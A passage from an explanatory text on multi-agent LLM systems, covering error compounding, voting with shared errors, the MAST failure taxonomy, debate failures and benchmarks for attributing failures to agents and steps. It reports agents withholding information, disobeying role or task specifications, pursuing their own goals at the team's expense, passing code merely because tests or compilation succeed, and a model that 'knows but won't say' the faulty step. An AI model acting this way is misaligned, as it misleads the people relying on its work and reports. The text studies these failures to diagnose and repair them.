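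The second column also deserves more weight than the first. The curve comes from the 17,000 steps that the single agent took in these same runs, so the first column mostly shows how well the product model fits its own data. The second column is a real test because the calculation used no results from the divided system, although Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis only after all the runs were complete. At depth 20, the divided system wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in its notes, but at depth 100 the two wrote about the same amount.

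The predictions leave out fees, one kind of transaction, because errors in them are not independent. A fee is a percentage of the current balance, so after one wrong balance every later fee is wrong even if the agent calculates it properly. In the divided system, fee failures rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth, although the context did not get longer. When Anchan and Sen counted only ledgers with the right final balance, the divided system still did better, by 64% to 49% at depth 20, 18% to 4% at depth 50 and 10% to 0% at depth 100.

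The steepness of the curve depends on what counts as a failure. In a separate pilot, the same model solved arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The share of wrong numbers hardly changed (5.5% with no added text, 6.0% with the most), but the share of answers without the requested final line rose from 0 to 25.5%. In 47 of the 51 answers missing that line, the number was right. For the booking company, the ledger's slope at short contexts is about 25 times the threshold at which dividing the work becomes worthwhile, while the arithmetic slope is too uncertain to place above or below that threshold. The company would have to measure the curve on its own task.

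### Voting and shared failures

A team can also have several agents do the same step and take a vote. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong only when at least two agents are wrong. The probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Agents built on the same model often make the same mistakes. Anchan and Sen model this as a common shock. With probability ρ, all agents give copies of one answer, and otherwise they answer independently. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then ρ. If ρ = 0.3 and each agent is wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote of three agents fails with probability 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2.8% = 5.0%.

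| Agents voting | Independent errors | Common shock, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 3.02% |

The failure rate in the right-hand column can't fall below 3%, however many agents vote. With five votes at each step of a 100-step task, the task succeeds 42% of the time if errors are independent and 2.6% of the time with the common shock. An unlimited number of votes would raise that 2.6% only to 4.8%.

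The correlation alone doesn't determine the floor. The same 10% error rate and correlation of 0.3 could also arise if each agent were slightly more likely to be wrong than right on one question in seven and rarely wrong on the others. A vote among many agents would then fail on all the hard questions, giving an error rate of about 14%, compared with 10% for a single agent. To predict whether voting will help, a company therefore needs to know how often most of its agents fail on the same question.

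Voting also uses a budget that one agent could spend on longer reasoning. At the same total budget, a large vote with an error floor of 3% is more accurate than a single agent whose error stays at 8% or above however long it reasons, but less accurate than one that can reduce its error to 2% by reasoning longer.

Suppose five coders in the booking workflow read the same task description, which omits the clock, and all follow the rule of using UTC. They agree every time and are wrong in 30 cases out of 100. Their errors have a correlation of 1, so a vote among them is no more accurate than one coder.

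### What the opposing results hold fixed

Published results on whether teams help often hold different things fixed, so they can seem to contradict each other. Tang and colleagues proved that a team's relative gain over a single agent grows without limit as the task gets longer. As Anchan and Sen describe the model, several agents answer each step independently, and a selector picks a correct answer with a fixed probability whenever there is one. The model also assumes that the single agent's accuracy doesn't fall as its context grows, that handoffs cause no loss, and that extra calls carry no penalty. The result is therefore about redundancy and gives no reason to divide a task into parts.

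For example, take three agents that are each right 90% of the time at each step, and a selector that picks a correct answer 98% of the time when there is one. After 50 steps, the team succeeds in 35% of runs and a single agent in 0.5%, a 67-fold gain. The gain keeps growing with more steps, but at 200 steps the team succeeds in only 1.4% of runs. With the common shock of 0.3, the team's success rate after 50 steps is 8% instead of 35%. *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) had already found in experiments that the gains from repeated sampling and voting increase with the number of reasoning steps.

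Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined voting with extreme division. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent made one move. It received the strategy, the position of all the disks and the previous move, and returned its move and the new position. Agents kept voting on each move until one answer led by *k* votes. If an agent is wrong with probability ε and there is only one competing wrong answer, the wrong answer wins with probability

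1 / (1 + ((1 − ε)/ε)^k)

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of completing the puzzle without error. A lead of three votes, which Meyerson and colleagues used, raises this to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The run had no errors, but the votes weren't fully independent. On some moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected from independent votes, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted reduced these shared errors.

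The result also depends on lossless handoffs. The next agent needs only the positions of the disks, since the prompt supplies a strategy that works. If each handoff incurred the loss of 0.02 nats used in the ledger illustration, the probability of success would be about e^(−20,971), however good the voting was. The booking workflow has no such complete state unless the planner writes one.

Dividing can also help on tasks closer to ordinary work. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which agents had to process investors' transactions embedded in long price tables. An expert-designed division of the work raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points. GPT-4o's score rose only from 22.1 to 22.6. This fits the model, since a shorter context does little to help an agent that fails even on short ones.

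Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, fix the total computing budget and treat the context window as a hard limit on how many reports one agent can read. If the window holds 8,000 tokens and each report has 400, one coordinator can read 20 reports, and a larger team needs layers of coordinators. Each layer combines several votes but also corrupts some of them. Suppose each coordinator takes a majority of three independent votes, and each agent is right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If one message in ten flips a vote, accuracy rises to 56.0% after one layer and keeps rising with further layers. If one message in five does, accuracy falls to 54.5% after one layer and approaches 50% with further layers. In this example, accuracy falls towards 50% once at least one vote in six is flipped, and shared errors lower that threshold.

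Even above that boundary, a team outperforms a single agent only if spreading the budget over more agents improves accuracy faster than giving it all to one. When accuracy is close to chance and one vote in ten is flipped, tripling the number of agents multiplies their margin over chance by about 1.2. The team then does better if tripling a single agent's budget would multiply its margin by less than that. Liu, Kong and Pei checked their boundaries only in simulations that share the model's assumptions.

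*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The tests used real agents with the same tools, prompts and maximum number of iterations. On a financial analysis task, a team with a central coordinator raised average success from 34.9% to 63.1%, since agents could examine news, filings and operations separately. On a planning game, all four kinds of team did worse than the single agent, with success falling from 56.8% to between 17.0% and 34.6%. To craft a wall in that game, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed the material and finished, while a team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, even though every agent could already see the inventory.

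Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict success. It correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but explained only about 37% of the variation in their success. A simpler version with just the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the measures of coordination added very little.

Their best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is a ratio of two estimated effects, one of which can't be distinguished from zero, so the true value could be far from 45%. The benchmark averages also include exceptions on both sides of the threshold. On office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9%, but a team in which all agents talk to each other scored 66.4%. On command-line tasks, a single agent scored 34.4%, but a team with a coordinator scored 27.8%. *Does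 Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) adds that researchers have derived such scaling principles on tasks without a user, and puts the burden of proof on the multi-agent design when a user is involved.

Equal iterations don't guarantee equal computation. Kim and colleagues report that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent, although elsewhere in the paper they describe total tokens as matched. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined how much the choice of comparison matters in nine published studies, including Kim and colleagues'. In one of the nine, by Choi and colleagues, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, which was better than a single answer (67.0%) but worse than a simple vote among the five answers from before the debate (74.7%).

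In the audit, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also included a vote, but in 53 of these the team did not beat the vote. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than votes or single agents with a matched resource. Six of the nine studies were already sceptical audits, so this average is weak evidence about multi-agent systems in general. Most of the comparisons also gave every agent the same evidence, unlike the booking workflow.

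Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the effect of dividing evidence among agents using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six facts that favoured the right one. The agents chose the right candidate in 18.2% of cases when they debated and 1.0% when they voted, with almost the same number of tokens. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and one agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time using about a thirtieth of the tokens. In the debates, all five agents mentioned both of their facts favouring the right candidate in only 6% of cases.

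## Classifying failures in recorded runs

Most of the experiments in the last section scored only the final answer. The booking company can count its wrong pages the same way, but it has to know what caused them before it repairs anything. One approach is to collect many traces and label what went wrong in each, using a taxonomy, a fixed list of defined failure types.

### The MAST taxonomy

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of failure types called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 traces from five systems, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. They didn't decide beforehand which failures to look for, and they read until they found no new types. Three annotators then refined the list over three rounds. In each round they labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised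 the definitions. The final taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result.

By the end, the annotators' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These annotators had worked out the definitions together, so newcomers might agree less. On two systems not used to develop the list, human annotators still reached 0.79.

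Labelling by hand is slow, so a language model, OpenAI's o1, labelled the full collection. It received each trace with the definitions and some labelled examples. On traces held out from the agreement studies, which covered at most 21 traces, it matched the experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. Agreement is high partly because most modes are absent from most traces. The published precision and recall imply that the experts marked a mode as present about 16% of the time, so an annotator that never reported a failure would have matched them on 84% of labels. The model missed 23% of the failures that the experts marked, and the experts had not marked 17% of the failures it reported.

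The current collection has 1,642 traces from seven systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT simulate software companies, HyperAgent repairs code, AG2 (formerly AutoGen) solves mathematics problems, a team built on the AppWorld benchmark operates everyday apps, and Magentic-One and OpenManus are general assistants. The underlying models are GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7b. The most frequent failure modes are repeating finished steps (15.7%), acting against stated reasoning (13.2%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%) and disobeying the task specification (11.8%). The percentages for all 14 modes add up to 100, so they are shares of labels rather than of runs.

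Weak models also have more influence on these shares. CodeLlama, the smallest model, received about 6.9 labels per run and Qwen about 2.5, so each CodeLlama run counts nearly three times as much as a Qwen run.

Cemri and colleagues also report that the systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. They measured this in 2025 with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, and they did not test all the systems on the same benchmark. The rates are therefore weak evidence about current systems and can't be used to rank the seven. In December 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues and researchers at IBM applied MAST to newer traces from agents that handle IT incidents. An October 2026 study of debating agents, described below, found wrong final answers in 3,543 of 7,300 runs (49%), but it used other tasks and mostly small or mid-sized open models.

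Comparisons within the collection are more informative than the overall rates. ChatDev and MetaGPT both ran the same 100 programming tasks with Qwen as the model. The annotator found that ChatDev's agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 runs and MetaGPT's in 3, while MetaGPT ended too early in 47 runs and ChatDev in 1. The differences must therefore come from the design of the workflow, unless the annotator reads the two systems' traces differently.

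### Failure modes as parts of the decision process

Each element of a Dec-POMDP can go wrong in its own way, so a failure label should suggest which element to change. The table assigns all 14 MAST modes to the elements they fit best and lists each mode's share of labels. This mapping is an interpretation and not part of MAST.

| What goes wrong | MAST modes | Element of the model | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
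| Information is lost or withheld | loss of conversation history (2.8%), conversation reset (2.2%), information withholding (0.85%) | observations | good for lost history; withholding is also an action by the sender |
| Records conflict | none | shared state | MAST has no mode for this |
| An agent acts outside its role | disobeying the role specification (1.5%) | permitted actions | good if software enforces the role, poor if only a prompt describes it |
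| The run stops too late or too early | unaware of termination conditions (12.4%), premature termination (6.2%) | the action that ends the run, and the horizon | good |
| Agents repeat finished steps | step repetition (15.7%) | observations, termination or policy | fits several elements |
| Checking is weak | no or incomplete verification (8.2%), incorrect verification (9.1%) | test results (observations) or reward | fits several elements |
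| An agent misuses what it has | reasoning-action mismatch (13.2%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), task derailment (7.4%), failure to ask for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) | the agent's policy | poor; the policy is not in the tuple |

The last row holds about 41% of the labels. These labels describe how badly the agents solve the problem that a Dec-POMDP models. They mostly record what Ao and colleagues call excess risk, the errors an agent makes even though its information was good enough to avoid them. The correspondence isn't exact, because an agent labeled as disobeying the task specification may never have received it.

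Weak checking can enter the model through the observation probabilities or the reward. If the reward depends on the customer seeing the right date, the booking tester's 60% detection rate is an observation probability, and better sample bookings would raise it. If the reward is 1 whenever all tests pass, the mistake is in the reward, and more training would not correct it. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program that ChatDev's reviewers accepted because it compiled, without checking it against the rules of chess.

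Lost or withheld information accounts for only about 6% of labels, which seems to conflict with the attention theorists give it. The choice of systems may partly explain this, since Amato describes the agents of ChatDev, MetaGPT and AutoGen as sharing all information, which leaves them little to withhold. Omissions are also harder to see than repetitions, because the annotator has to know what an agent could have passed on. In 400 runs with Qwen and CodeLlama, the model annotator found withholding only twice. The validation figures combine all failure modes, so they don't show how many cases of withholding it missed.

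Shared files can still cause failures, even though the row for conflicting records is empty. Errors from overlapping edits, which a later section covers, would have to go under a neighbouring label such as incorrect verification. Badly formatted output has no mode of its own either, although it can be the main problem. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system that recruits a team of agents for each task, using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. It reports that formatting caused 57% of AgentVerse's errors on a mathematics benchmark and 53% on a test of broad knowledge. In the formal model, a formatting error occurs when the agent produces text that the scaffold can't turn into any permitted action.

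### The ChatDev repair

ChatDev's agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. Cemri and colleagues noticed that the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended its discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the requirements. In MAST, this counts as disobeying a role. The researchers rewrote the role prompts so that only the superior agent could end a conversation, and success on 32 small programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

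This is a rise from 8 tasks to 11. Cemri and colleagues report no repeated runs for ChatDev, and if we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, so the three extra successes could easily be luck. Besides changing the chief executive's authority, the new prompts told the tester to check edge cases and not to be satisfied with superficial ones, and gave the programmer and the reviewer more specific duties. Even if the gain is real, any of these changes could have produced it.

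A cleaner test would change only who may end a conversation. It would need about 370 independent runs of each version, or roughly 12 per task, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 25% to 34.4% at the 5% significance level. The test could also enforce the rule in software by removing "end" from the chief product officer's permitted actions, since a prompt only makes that agent less likely to end the discussion.

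A larger change had more effect. ChatDev solved 13 of the 32 tasks (40.6%) when it could finish only after the chief technology officer had confirmed that the program satisfied all reviews, but this sample is also small. The AG2 tests provide better evidence because Cemri and colleagues repeated each one six times on 200 mathematics problems. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt with a verification step raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, but a new team of three specialised agents reached only 85.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the original. With GPT-4o, both changes raised accuracy from about 84% to 89%. Workflow design can therefore affect accuracy even when the model stays the same, but a repair that works with one model may not work with another.

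### Communication failures in debates

MAST covers many kinds of workflow. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) concentrate on debates. Three, five or seven agents usually answer a question separately, then revise their answers after reading each other's. The questions came from eight datasets on subjects including finance, medicine, ethics and coding, and most debates had at most five rounds. Of the 3,543 runs that ended with a wrong answer, the researchers kept the 3,211 that had more than one round.

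Language models did most of the work of building the taxonomy. They summarised each failed run, proposed labels and grouped the labels under six headings: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and use of tools or evidence. As a check, three people described the errors in each of 200 runs without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of these errors fitted one of its detailed labels.

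Recovery failures appeared in 94.9% of the failed runs and consensus failures in 83.4%. The two most common detailed labels were persistent wrong framing (62.1%), in which agents keep a mistaken interpretation after someone has corrected it, and premature consensus (59.6%). Pitre and colleagues conclude that the main problem is often the failure to correct a mistake rather than the mistake itself.

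This conclusion follows partly from how the runs were selected. A debate normally stops as soon as all agents agree, so a group that agrees on a wrong answer in the first round never enters the collection. In every collected run, the agents had at least one chance to correct their answer and still ended with a wrong one. Pitre and colleagues also point out that their collection leaves out software-development agents and teams that work through shared files. It contains coding problems, but nothing like the booking workflow.

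Their figures on majorities don't depend on this selection. The initial majority was wrong in 61% of debates, and only about a third of these ended with the right answer. Correct majorities survived in 91% of cases. Pitre and colleagues also compared pairs of designs that differed in one respect on the same questions. Letting agents retrieve evidence lowered the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not lower it significantly. Because they chose the designs, these comparisons are better evidence about causes than label counts are.

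The same study tried to predict errors one round before they start, using a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees. Its only inputs were the agents' answers, changes of answer and stated confidence. The test set had 304 debates, paired so that each question had one debate that ended in a right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer.

| Error | Warnings that were right | Errors caught in time | Accuracy | Accuracy if it never warned |
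|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 60% | 69% | 66% | 56% |
| Failed recovery after disagreement | 52% | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| Failed recovery after an agent gave no answer | 88% | 74% | 89% | 69% |

The paper's introduction claims "very high recall", meaning that the predictor catches nearly all errors. Of the methods tested, a simple rule that warns whenever agents disagree came closest. It caught 96–98% of errors, but at most 46% of its warnings were right. For the error in the table's last row, a rule that warns whenever an agent gives no answer did about as well as the random forest, catching 92% of errors with 74% of warnings right. All these scores measure agreement with labels from a language model, and they don't show that acting on a warning would improve the final answer.

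### Labels in successful runs

A label that is common in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. Cemri and colleagues compared the labels in failed and successful runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, using an annotator that did not know the outcomes. Their percentages imply 22 successful and 38 failed runs across the two systems. Successful runs averaged about 1.0 labels and failed runs about 1.3.

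They suggest that information withholding and not recognising when to stop are especially harmful because they appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. In whole runs, there were two cases of withholding and four of not recognising when to stop, all in failed runs. These are too few to support the conclusion, because even if neither mode were related to failure, all its cases would fall in failed runs by chance about 40% of the time for withholding and 15% for not recognising when to stop.

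Pitre and colleagues had 500 successful debates labelled for comparison, and 91.2% of them contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates (35%), but premature consensus appeared in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of the failed ones. The annotator's prompt for failed debates included the outcome and an instruction to explain the failure, while the prompt for successful debates did not reveal the outcome.

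In the data for the early-warning test, a single annotator labelled right and wrong debates on the same questions without knowing the outcomes, and premature consensus was nearly as common in the right debates as in the wrong ones. The definitions and the annotating model had also changed, so the prompt may not be the only reason that the gap disappeared. Still, the original 71% is not good evidence that premature consensus causes wrong answers.

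### Overlapping causes and different annotators

Suppose the booking company's planner never writes the required clock into the task description, and 12 pages in 100 are still wrong after testing as a result. A careful annotator would mark information withholding in all 100 runs and incorrect verification in the 12 where the tester passed a wrong page. A planner that always writes the clock would prevent all 12 failures, and so would a tester that catches every wrong page. But the tester looks like the more urgent problem, because runs marked for verification always fail, while runs marked for withholding fail 12% of the time. Adding up the failures each repair would prevent also gives 24, although only 12 exist.

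An annotator who reads only the failed runs would count 12 cases of each and might also count 12 cases of a coder that did not ask. The company therefore can't use such counts to divide the failures among causes, but it can use them to help choose which repairs to test. The reduction in wrong pages then measures how much each repair helps.

Labels are less reliable when different failures have similar symptoms. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between individual failure modes and warn that a model annotator may confuse different root causes. For example, if a coder doesn't use local time, the planner may not have passed on the requirement, the scaffold may have deleted it, or the coder may have ignored it, and each cause needs a different repair.

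*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several valid explanations, so its benchmark keeps the judgements of several experts for each trace. If so, a kappa of 0.88 after rounds of discussion may partly reflect a shared decision about which explanation to prefer. A model annotator's labels can also vary from run to run. When Pitre and colleagues had the same debates labelled twice for premature consensus, with nearly identical definitions, the labels agreed in 81% of cases (a kappa of 0.62).

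### Failures that arise only from interaction

A trace can also contain a failure that is no single agent's fault. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Gradient Institute with Australian government support, covers such failures in organisations that control all of their agents. It warns that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together. Of its six failure modes, only cascading reliability failures also apply to an agent working alone. In its example, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and a purchasing agent accepts the number and places rush orders.

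The other five modes require several agents:

- Communication failures occur when agents misinterpret or lose information, or talk in circles.
- Monoculture collapse occurs when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Conformity bias leads agents to reinforce each other's errors.
- Deficient theory of mind means that agents act on wrong assumptions about what the others know or want.
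- Mixed motives arise when agents pursue their own goals at the expense of the whole, which a formal model can represent only with separate rewards.

In the booking workflow, the planner writes the clock only for local time, but the coder takes a missing clock to mean local time. This mismatch is a case of wrong assumptions about another agent. Testing each agent with a partner that shares its convention would not reveal the problem, and an annotator who had to blame one agent could choose either.

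Monoculture collapse is also hard to find because no single trace can show it. If three agents give the same wrong answer, the trace looks the same whether they share a weakness or made independent mistakes. Suppose each agent is wrong 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question. All three are wrong in about 1 run in 1,000 if their errors are independent, and in about 31 runs in 1,000 with the common shock of 0.3 from the last section. The company would have to count unanimous errors over many runs to tell the two apart.

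Reid and colleagues also distinguish a failure mode, which is a way a system can fail, from a risk, which includes how likely the failure is and how much harm it does. A count of failure labels gives the same weight to a repeated step that only wastes tokens as to a wrong date that makes a customer miss a booking.

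## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Counts of failure types help the booking company choose which repairs to test, but after the complaint from Auckland it has to find out where a single run went wrong. Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. In this run, the page needed local time, but the planner did not specify that in the task description, the coder used UTC, and the tester passed the page because all its sample bookings fell at hours when the UTC and local dates are the same. A different choice by any one of these agents would have given the customer the right page.

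### Two definitions of the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this task into a formal problem. In their definition, a mistake at step *t* is a decisive error if the recorded run τ fails but a corrected version succeeds. The corrected version, τ⁽ᵗ⁾, keeps every step before *t*, replaces the action at *t* with a correct one and adjusts the later actions. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts:

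responsible step = min { t : τ fails and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ succeeds }

All three choices in the booking run are decisive errors, because changing any one of them would have prevented the failure. If the planner specifies which clock to use, the coder follows it. If the planner doesn't but the coder uses local time anyway, the page is right. If the tester picks a booking from an hour when the dates differ, the page fails the test and the coder repairs it. The planner is responsible because its error came first.

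Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point at which failure becomes inevitable:

responsible step = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

After the planner's omission and the coder's choice, the run could still succeed, because the tester might catch the error. Success became impossible only when the tester passed the page and ended the run, so here the tester is responsible. Chen and colleagues explain that if a later agent has the job of checking, an earlier mistake remains recoverable until that agent misses it.

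Neither definition works if taken literally. Zhang and colleagues let the later actions change "to ensure correctness". Suppose the planner had first opened the wrong file and closed it again. If that step were corrected and every later action were also right, the planner would write the clock and the run would succeed, so the harmless slip would count as the earliest decisive error. To avoid this, one has to assume that the agents respond to the correction as they normally would. Their responses are partly random, so a corrected run has a probability of success instead of a fixed outcome.

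The word "feasible" makes the other definition hard to apply. A language model can write almost anything, so the tester could in principle run another test at any moment before the command that ends the run. If that counts as feasible, the definition would nearly always pick one of the last steps. The annotators evidently read it differently, since most of the steps they labelled for two of their three systems come early in the run. The result also depends on the agents' duties. If the company had no tester, the formula would select the coder, which could have guessed local time, whereas the principle about checking would select the planner, because no agent was responsible for catching the omission.

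### How much each step lowered the chance of success

Both definitions select a single step. We can also calculate how much each step lowered the expected success, given that the request required local time. Suppose the tester again catches a wrong clock with probability 0.6, and that the planner normally specifies the clock and its omission here was a rare slip.

| Point in the run | Expected success | Drop |
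|---|---|---|
| before the planner acts | 1 | |
| after the planner omits the clock | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| after the coder uses UTC | 0.6 | 0 |
| after the tester passes the page | 0 | 0.6 |

The coder's drop is zero because a coder that finds no clock always uses UTC, so its choice was already certain. Training methods can use similar differences to divide a team's reward, as a later section explains.

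The 0.4 drop in expected success attributed to the planner depends on the starting value. If the planner omits the clock from one in five such descriptions, expected success starts at 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, and the drop is 0.32. If the planner's prompt has no instruction to include the clock, expected success starts at 0.6 and the planner's step does not lower it. The fault then lies with whoever wrote the prompt, and no step in the trace records that.

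Cause, blame and the best point of repair can therefore differ. The coder's use of UTC was a cause of the wrong page, since local time would have prevented it. But the coder hardly deserves blame, because nothing it read mentioned local time. Changing its default to local time would have fixed this run, but among requests where the planner omits the clock, it would raise wrong pages from 12 in 100 to 28. Adding one sample booking from an hour when the UTC and local dates differ would let the tester catch every wrong clock, whatever its origin. That may be the best repair even if the company holds the planner responsible.

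Studying only failed runs also misses the omissions that the tester makes up for. *MASIF* (2026) examines errors that don't decide the outcome, in both successful and failed runs.

### Language models as judges

Zhang and colleagues also built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer questions meant for general-purpose assistants. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other is Magentic-One, whose logs have 5 to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures, about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and the three discussed these until they agreed.

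The study tested three ways of using a language model as a judge:

- All-at-once: the judge reads the question and the whole log, then names an agent and a step.
- Step-by-step: the judge reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the judge says which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half. A run of 60 steps takes about six such decisions.

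The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o as the judge, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | 52.7% | 13.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| Step-by-step | 30.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 20.3% | 44.0% | 6.9% |

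The best average accuracies, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log helped the judge compare agents, but on short logs the judge then found the right step less often than random guessing would. The step-by-step method was better at finding steps but used about five times as many tokens on the Magentic-One logs. On the longest logs, every method had a step accuracy close to zero.

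These figures are now a historical baseline, because *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the Magentic-One logs. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent, with 66.7% on the short logs and 82.1% on the Magentic-One logs.

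The comparison with 2025 is inexact because the newer test set seems to cover only about half of the benchmark. All of these percentages are multiples of 1/63 or 1/28, which suggests 63 short and 28 long logs. The 39.3% would then be 11 of 28 logs, with a standard error of about 9 points, but the rise from 7.9% is still too large to be chance. On the long logs, the commercial models got 7 to 11 of the 28 right and the best of the seven small models got 3, which contradicts Zheng and colleagues' claim that the commercial models only modestly outperform much smaller ones.

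### What fuller traces add

A Who&When log contains what the agents wrote but not the full prompts they received. In the booking run, such a log would show that the coder used the server's clock but not whether the employee's request was in the coder's prompt. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute 21% or more of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

The TraceElephant benchmark records each agent's complete input as well as its output, the tool results and the system's configuration. Its 220 failures come from Magentic-One, from a system that assembles a new team for each task, and from SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose modules count as separate components. The best method without replay uses an agent that searches the trace for relevant fields. It identified the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30% with full traces, compared with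 54% and 17% with only the outputs. The paper reports the gain for steps as 76%, which is the relative increase; accuracy rose by 13 percentage points.

TraceElephant also lets the judge rerun the system from a suspected step. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the judge found the correct step in about six more of the 220 failures. Step accuracy for Magentic-One was 8% when the labelled step came in the first third of the run and 52% when it came in the last third. Judges are therefore most likely to miss failures such as a planner's omission, because the effects appear much later.

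### Disputed labels and shortcuts

A judge that named the planner in the booking run would be right under Who&When's definition and wrong under TraceElephant's. Annotators disagree even when they use the same definition. In TraceElephant's first round of independent labels, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps in one run may meet the test for a decisive error. Choosing the earliest one makes the label unique, but repairing one of the others may work equally well.

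A judge can agree closely with the labels without understanding the run. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an audit by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time on existing benchmarks. The same rule did no better than chance on failures whose decisive step replay could confirm. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* therefore requires a method to beat three rules that ignore the run's content: always name the first, the middle or the last step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that predictors that never compared one step with another matched or beat GPT-4.1 on every benchmark it examined.

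Researchers can avoid disputes about where a failure began by inserting the error themselves, since they then know its origin. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) report in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that Who&When Pro, a successor to the original benchmark, has 12,326 labels from runs in which researchers replayed the beginning exactly and then injected one error. Inserted errors may, however, be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

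### Reading the answer from a model's activations

A judge may also contain information about the faulty step that doesn't appear in its answer. Zheng and colleagues looked for it in seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each model read a transcript once, and they recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute, at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to separate the steps labelled as faulty from all others. In a new transcript, the step with the highest score is the prediction.

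For the largest model, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompting methods. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap". They tried to close it with grafting, which changes the model's computation as it answers. Some of the model's attention heads, the parts that weigh earlier text, tend to focus on the labelled step, while others contribute most to the step number in the answer. Grafting takes a vote among the first group and pushes the output of the second toward the winning number. This raised the largest model's step accuracy on short logs to 30.2%.

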